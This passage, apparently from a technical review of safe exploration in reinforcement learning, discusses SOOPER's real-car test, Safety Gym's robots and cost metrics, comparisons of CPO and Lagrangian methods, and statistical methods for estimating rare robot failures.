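The physical test used a small remote-controlled car that received 60 commands per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Delays in the controls and in the motion-capture system that tracked the car made the task harder. The baseline came from a physics simulator.

At each step, the reward was the distance gained towards the goal, plus 1 for being close to it and minus penalties for large or abrupt commands. The cost was

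$$c_t = \sum_{i=1}^{3}\mathbb{1}\big[\lVert x_t-p_i\rVert<\rho_i\big]\,E_t \;+\; \mathbb{1}\big[x_t\notin\mathcal{V}\big],$$

where $x_t$ is the car's position, $p_i$ and $\rho_i$ are the position and radius of tyre $i$, $E_t$ is the car's kinetic energy and $\mathcal{V}$ is the permitted area. Each indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so hitting a tyre at 2 metres per second costs four times as much as hitting it at 1 metre per second. A light touch uses up only a little of the budget.

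Over five runs, SOOPER ended with roughly twice the baseline's reward, and its average cost stayed within the budget throughout training. The researchers repeated the experiment with a baseline trained on 25,000 recorded steps from the real car, about ten minutes of driving. SOOPER again improved on the baseline and stayed within the budget. The researchers had collected the recorded steps with the simulator-trained policy, so the second test still depended on an earlier safe policy.

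These results are stronger evidence for SOOPER than the simulations, because the real car differed from the simulator in ways the researchers had not chosen. But the baseline was deliberately cautious, which left a lot of room for improvement. The tyres also stayed in place, and hitting one did little harm. A low average cost over a few runs does not show how often a full-size car would hit a pedestrian.

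### From the proof to the neural network

The theory requires a range of models that contains the true one with high probability. The tested version relies on disagreement among several neural networks, as ActSafe's does, so it can miss mistakes that all the networks share. It also has to learn the reward and cost functions, which the main proof assumes are known. Wendl and colleagues outline how to extend the proof to this case, but this requires similar assumptions about those functions.

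The size of the uncertainty charge differs as well. The safety theorem uses

$$\lambda = \bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{(1+\sqrt{k})\,\beta}{\sigma},$$

where $k$ is the number of state variables, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the random noise, $\beta$ sets the width of the plausible range and $\bar C$ is at least the largest cost per step. With $\bar C = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$, $k = 4$, $\beta = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the charge is 5,940 per unit of uncertainty. Even an uncertainty of 0.0001 at every step would then add about 59 to the estimated cost of an episode. With a budget of 10, the baseline would take over immediately.

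In practice, the researchers treated $\lambda$ as an adjustable setting. On the pole task, higher values kept the agent within the budget more reliably but reduced its reward. The experiments also measured undiscounted cost, while the theorem bounds discounted cost.

### Resets and average costs

SOOPER assumes that training consists of separate episodes. After each one, someone returns the car to a starting position, and the agent gets a new cost budget. If the budget is 10 per episode, the total expected cost can reach 10,000 over 1,000 episodes. A robot that works continuously in a hospital has no natural moment for a reset, and a fault in one hour may still affect it in the next. Wendl and colleagues name learning from a single uninterrupted run as an open problem.

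The paper also leaves open how to guarantee with high probability that the agent stays out of particular states. SOOPER's budget limits only the average cost. The car's cost function penalizes hard collisions more than light ones, but it does not rule out hard ones.

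## Safety Gym: how safe exploration is measured

Some of SOOPER's simulated tests came from Safety Gym, a set of environments that OpenAI released in November 2019 for comparing safe exploration methods. Until then, researchers had used different environments and different measures. Achiam and colleagues, for example, compared cost curves by eye, while Saunders and colleagues counted catastrophes. OpenAI's release announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), describes the goal as algorithms that are safe even while they learn, like a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any. Meeting that goal depends on what happens during training, but many evaluations look mainly at the finished policy.

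### Robots, tasks and hazards

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) combines three simulated robots with three tasks. The Point robot moves on a flat surface, with one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two separately driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs with three controls each. Depending on the task, the robot has to reach a series of goal positions, press the correct button among several, or push a box to a target.

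It also has to avoid some of the following:

- hazards, which are circles on the ground that the robot can enter but shouldn't
- vases, which stand for fragile objects
- pillars, which do not move
- gremlins, which move about quickly
- buttons other than the correct one

Each combination of robot and task has one level with no dangers, one with some and one with many, which makes 9 environments without constraints and 18 with them. The layout changes at random in every episode, so the robot cannot succeed by memorising a route.

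The cost is 1 for any step in which the robot makes unsafe contact or enters an unsafe area, regardless of what it hits or how hard. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues limited the average cost to 25 per 1,000-step episode. A robot could therefore be unsafe in an average of 2.5 per cent of steps and still count as safe. The Point and Car robots trained for 10 million steps, so a run that met the limit throughout could include 250,000 unsafe steps.

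### Final cost and cost rate

Ray and colleagues recommend three measures. Final return is the average reward per episode at the end of training, and final cost is the average cost per episode at that point. The cost rate covers the whole of training:

$$\rho_c = \frac{\text{total cost during training}}{\text{number of training steps}}.$$

With 1,000-step episodes and a limit of 25, the average training episode is within the limit if the cost rate is at most 0.025.

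The following invented example shows why final cost is not enough. Two methods each train for 10,000 episodes:

| Episodes | Average cost, method A | Average cost, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2,000 | 20 | 180 |
| 2,001–4,000 | 22 | 90 |
| 4,001–6,000 | 24 | 40 |
| 6,001–8,000 | 24 | 26 |
| 8,001–10,000 | 24 | 24 |
| Unsafe steps in total | 228,000 | 720,000 |
| Cost rate | 0.023 | 0.072 |

Both methods have a final cost of 24, so they would look equally safe if we compared only the finished policies. But method B caused more than three times as much harm during training. This difference matters a great deal if the robot learns in an occupied building, though not if all the training takes place in a simulator.

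The cost rate can hide harm done early in training if the run is very long, as Ray and colleagues acknowledge. If method B trained for another 40,000 episodes at a cost of 20 per episode, its cost rate would fall to 0.030 although its total harm would more than double. Ray and colleagues also note that the cost rate does not reflect instability. A robot with a cost of 25 in every episode has the same cost rate as one that alternates between 0 and 50.

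### CPO against the Lagrangian methods

Ray and colleagues compared Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which limits each policy update, with two Lagrangian methods, which penalize cost with an adjustable weight. They also ran PPO and TRPO without constraints. The table gives averages over the 18 environments, relative to unconstrained PPO. Excess cost is the part of the final cost above 25.

| Method | Final return | Excess cost | Cost rate |
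|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

CPO earned much more reward than the Lagrangian methods but removed only about 40 per cent of the excess cost. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that exceeds the cost limit below any agent that stays within it, so they judged that CPO performed poorly. They attribute this to approximation errors in its updates and infer that these environments are harder than those where Achiam and colleagues found CPO superior.

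The comparison is not entirely fair to CPO. Ray and colleagues left out the learned failure predictor that had lowered CPO's costs in most of the original experiments. They also tuned the settings by hand and ran each method only three times per environment. The Lagrangian methods were safe partly because they achieved so little, and with the four-legged Doggo, neither got more than about 5 per cent of PPO's return.

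In a later test, the ranking of methods depended on the task. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) compared five methods on a task where a point robot circles inside a boundary. CPO ended with a cost of 13, while TRPO-Lagrangian ended with a cost of 75 and less reward. On a task with goals and hazards, CPO had the higher cost, 43 compared with 27 for TRPO-Lagrangian, and neither met the limit of 25. These figures also come from three runs per method.

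### Successors to Safety Gym

Safety Gym relied on a software package that stopped receiving updates after 2021. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (*Safety-Gymnasium*, 2023) rebuilt Safety Gym on current software and added robots, speed limits, camera-based tasks and tasks for several agents at once. They also published 16 algorithms and analysed them on 54 environments. *GUARD* (2023) is another benchmark that builds on Safety Gym.

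Researchers have since used Safety-Gymnasium to test methods that act outside the policy update. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports that filtering the agent's actions can greatly reduce or eliminate violations during training there, while the agent earns at least as much reward as with constrained learning methods. Such a filter requires prior knowledge of which actions are unsafe, whereas the methods in Ray and colleagues' comparison had to learn this from violations.

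The largest recent comparison uses a much faster simulator. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, ran seven safe learning methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten runs of 500 million steps each. They did not include CPO. No method was best everywhere:

- P3O, which raises its penalty when the policy breaks the limit, earned the most reward of any safe method in 8 of the 24 settings, but stayed within the limit in only 71 per cent of them.
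- FOCOPS, which limits the size of updates as CPO does, was best in 6 settings and safe in 83 per cent.
- PPO-Lagrangian was safe in 96 per cent but best in only 2.

When the agent had to learn from camera images instead of exact measurements, it did not learn a meaningful policy on five of the eight tasks, even without a safety constraint.

Tomilin and colleagues also measured how far four of the methods went over the limit during training. They averaged the excess over the whole run and divided it by the limit. The steady robot with a cost of 25 scores 0 on this measure, and the one that alternates between 0 and 50 scores 0.5. On a task where a humanoid had to keep below a speed limit, all four methods ended within the limit, but three had exceeded it earlier in training. P3O's average excess was larger than the limit itself. The fourth method, FOCOPS, stayed within the limit throughout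 but hardly learned the task.

The ranking of methods can depend on chance and on settings unrelated to safety. Tomilin and colleagues repeated the easiest level with 20 seeds, which are starting values for the random number generator. With three seeds, the 95 per cent confidence interval extended about 40 per cent either side of the average score, compared with 22 per cent for five seeds. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to give similar scores, so their interval was narrower than the one for all 20. On a box-pushing task, changing one general PPO setting raised the rewards of three methods from a range of 25 to 34 to about 81, which put them ahead of FOCOPS.

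### Violations that nobody counts

Ray and colleagues recommend counting everything the agent does while learning, not just its behaviour in separate tests. Recent evaluations often rely on separate tests instead. Tomilin and colleagues calculated their excess costs from evaluation episodes, and *CAPSULE* (2026) counts violations in ten evaluation episodes after each update. An agent usually behaves more randomly in training than in evaluation, so these figures can miss harm caused by exploration.

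*CSPO* measures how often the average cost exceeds the limit and how long it takes to fall back, but counts violations only after the first 30 per cent of training. This suits a comparison of how steadily methods behave later in training, but as a measure of safe exploration it leaves out what is probably the most dangerous period. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) states that its method does not effectively control the cost incurred during data collection while its cost estimates are unreliable, especially early in training. In Eckel and colleagues' experiments, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian generally had their longest unbroken violations in the first third of training.

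*Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the total number of violations during training and the point by which 90 per cent of them had occurred. Together, these figures show whether the agent became safer or kept failing at the same rate.

### One severe breach

Even when every cost is counted, the average can hide a disastrous episode. Suppose a robot spends 10 steps in a hazard in each of 99 episodes, then gets stuck there for all 1,000 steps of the hundredth. Its average cost is 19.9, which is within the limit of 25.

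The largest cost recorded in any episode, here 1,000, would reveal the problem. But it can only grow as training continues, so it is comparable only between runs of equal length. How well it reflects the severity of a collision also depends on how the cost is defined. In Safety Gym, a violent collision that lasts one step adds 1, the same as brushing against a vase. SOOPER's race car incurred a cost based on its kinetic energy, so its largest cost would have been a better measure of severity.

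*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the largest violation over 10,000 test episodes, the share of episodes with no violation, and the safety rate of the worst of ten training runs. These measures are useful for judging finished policies, but they do not cover safety during training.

Eckel and colleagues measure how long violations last. For each training episode, they divide the length of the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps by the length of the episode, so a run of 10 steps in a 50-step episode gives 0.2. They then take the highest value in each batch of episodes and average the highest tenth of these maximums.

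This measure was tested on a simple task where the agent has to get close to the centre of a forbidden circle without entering it. In the hardest version, CPO and WCSAC had the same cost rate, 0.11. In the last third of training, however, the longest run of violations averaged 10 steps for CPO and 25 for WCSAC, or 0.20 and 0.50 of an episode. WCSAC still ended with the safer policy. Its final cost was almost zero, while CPO's was 8.3, above the limit of 5.

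A low value can also be misleading. TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest score on the same task, 0.19, even though it entered the forbidden area in every episode. It took the shortest route straight through, so each violation was brief. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading the measure together with the average cost.

### Interventions and their outcomes

For a robot with an emergency brake or a recovery policy, researchers can also count interventions and work out how often the robot survives them. Neither figure is enough without the other, as this invented example shows:

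| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 1,000 | 100 |
| Interventions survived | 95% | 98% |
| Failures after an intervention | 50 | 2 |
| Failures without an intervention | 5 | 90 |
| Total failures | 55 | 92 |

Robot B needs help less often and nearly always survives, yet it fails more often in total because its trigger misses most of the dangers. This happened with Thananjeyan and colleagues' surgical robot, where the recovery policy was not active in any of the violations. Few interventions can mean either that the policy is safe or that the trigger is not sensitive enough.

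Survival after a handover also differs from the expected cost after it, which Wendl and colleagues try to limit in their proof for SOOPER. If the budget is 10, a crash has a cost of 100 and everything else has a cost of zero, the robot can crash in one episode out of ten and still stay within the budget.

### What zero failures prove

A robot that never fails in a test may still have a high failure rate. If it fails in a share $p$ of independent trials, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate compatible with a clean record at 95 per cent confidence is the one for which this chance is 5 per cent:

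$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Trials without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

SAFER's 30 doorway attempts without a collision are therefore compatible with a collision rate of almost one in ten. To support a claim of at most one failure in a thousand, the robot would need about 3,000 trials with no failures, or about 4,700 with one failure.

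The same calculation applies to training runs. If a method produces a safe policy in three out of three runs, up to 63 per cent of its runs could still produce an unsafe policy. Testing the three policies for thousands of episodes each does not lower this figure, because it measures only how safe those three are.

The trials must also resemble the conditions of use and have independent outcomes. A thousand laps on the same dry floor are little evidence of safety on a wet one. During training, the policy changes between trials, so a record without failures puts an upper limit only on the average failure rate of the policies used so far. A robot could complete 2,999 episodes with harmless policies, then switch to one that fails half the time and complete the next episode by luck.

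*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car company that considers one crash worse than losing 100 million miles of good driving. The company would need to test the car for at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that it is worth using. To be 95 per cent confident, it would need about 300 million miles without a crash.

### Estimating rare failures from near-failures

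Near-failures are more common than failures, so researchers can use them to estimate failure rates that are too low to measure directly. Suppose a robot comes within 15 centimetres of an obstacle in one episode out of ten. In a tenth of those episodes it gets within 10 centimetres, in a tenth of those within 5, and in a tenth of those it collides. The collision rate is then $0.1^4$, or one in 10,000, although each stage has a one-in-ten chance once the robot has reached the stage before. Subset simulation, an established method, estimates the probability of each stage separately by starting new simulations from the near-failures of the previous stage.

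On a real robot, researchers may have data only for the first three stages and have to assume the last one follows the same pattern. The assumption fails if the robot behaves differently close to the obstacle, for example if its brakes lock during a hard stop. It also fails for obstacles the robot's sensors can't detect.

Learning can also change the pattern, because a policy may learn to avoid the alarm instead of the danger. SAFER's hour-long drives had about seven hard brakings per collision with the brake alone and three with the full system, but the counts are too small to rule out chance.

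Uesato and colleagues instead use actual failures from earlier, weaker versions of the same agent. These versions fail more often than the finished agent, but often in similar situations. The researchers train a neural network on those failures to predict how likely the agent is to fail from a given starting condition, then test the finished agent mainly where the predicted risk is high.

To estimate the overall failure rate, evaluators can draw starting conditions at random and keep each one with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk. They then correct for this selection by giving less weight to failures in conditions that were more likely to be kept. Suppose 1 per cent of starting conditions are hard, with a predicted risk of 0.25, and the rest are easy, with a predicted risk of 0.0001. Evaluators would keep half of the hard conditions and 1 per cent of the easy ones,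 so about a third of the tests would use hard conditions. If the agent actually fails in 1 per cent of hard conditions and never in easy ones, its overall failure rate is one in 10,000. It would fail about three times in 1,000 tests chosen this way, compared with an average of 0.1 times in 1,000 random tests. The predictor overestimates the risk of hard conditions 25-fold here, but the correction prevents this from biasing the estimate.

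The experiments used a simulated racing car and a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. The table gives the median number of episodes needed to find one failure and the number needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95 per cent reliability.

| | Random testing | With the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Car: find one failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid: find one failure | 110,000 | 33 |
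| Car: estimate the rate | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid: estimate the rate | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The humanoid had trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes, so even a random test as long as its training could easily have missed every failure. Replaying situations where the agent had failed during training usually found failures faster than random testing. But in one case it found none, because the agent had learned to handle those situations without becoming safe in general.

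The predictor can fail in the same way if the finished agent has new weaknesses. Suppose the agent in the example above also fails in one out of 10,000 easy conditions, which doubles its true failure rate. Only about 660 of the 1,000 tests start from easy conditions, so there is a 94 per cent chance that none of them reveals the extra risk. The estimate is still correct on average over many repetitions, because a failure in easy conditions gets a very large weight when it does occur, but this doesn't help someone who runs the set of tests only once. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is insufficient when the finished agent fails in ways unlike those of earlier versions.

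This is a particular problem for safe exploration. The humanoid's predictor learned from many falls in a simulator, but an agent that avoids failure throughout training provides no such examples. Researchers would have to use near-failures or simulated failures instead, and these may not resemble real ones.

### From the simulator to the machine

After a simulated fall, the next episode starts with an undamaged robot, but a real fall may bend a leg. This makes the next attempt harder, and the learning algorithm then gets data from a robot that moves differently. A simulator also resets the environment without human work. A Safety Gym run with the Point robot has 10,000 episodes, each with a new layout. If a person needed five minutes to rearrange a real room each time, the resets would take more than 800 hours.

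Training time is another obstacle. The 500 million steps in Tomilin and colleagues' runs correspond to about 289 days of continuous movement for their four-legged robot. Methods that need this much experience will probably have to do most of their learning in simulation, so their violation counts are weak evidence of how they would behave if they learned on a physical machine from the start.

Simulators also label costs perfectly. Safety Gym tracks the position of every object and records every contact. By default, it calculates the robot's distance readings from those positions, with separate readings for each kind of object, so the readings always distinguish a vase from a pillar. A real robot needs a detector for violations. If the detector misses a tenth of them, a recorded cost of 24 corresponds to a true cost of almost 27, which is over the limit of 25.

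*safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) makes simulated tests more realistic by adding repeatable disturbances to the robot's commands, measurements and mass. These tests measure how well a method copes with those kinds of errors, but a real machine can also have faults that nobody thought to simulate.

Benchmarks are still useful for comparing methods under equal conditions, with far more runs than a laboratory could do on hardware. They also expose weaknesses. If a method goes far over its cost limit in a simulator with perfect cost labels, there is little reason to expect it to do better on a robot with imperfect ones. Success in the simulator is much weaker evidence of how the method will perform on a robot, and it doesn't provide a failure rate for the real machine.

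### What a report should state

Readers can judge a claim of safe exploration only if the researchers report at least the following:

- The prior knowledge that the method used, such as a baseline policy, a simulator, demonstrations or a smoothness bound, and where it came from.
- All failures during pre-training. These include falls while a recovery policy is still learning, as in SafeExplorer, and any violations before the official count begins, as with ActSafe's camera-based agent.
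- Failures in the trial runs that the researchers used to choose settings. These runs are harmless in a simulator, but on a real robot each one could do damage.
- Every violation during training, with its time, severity and duration, taken from the episodes in which the agent was learning.
- The number of interventions, how many of them ended in failure, and how many failures happened without one.
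- The number of seeds and the result of each run, including the worst.
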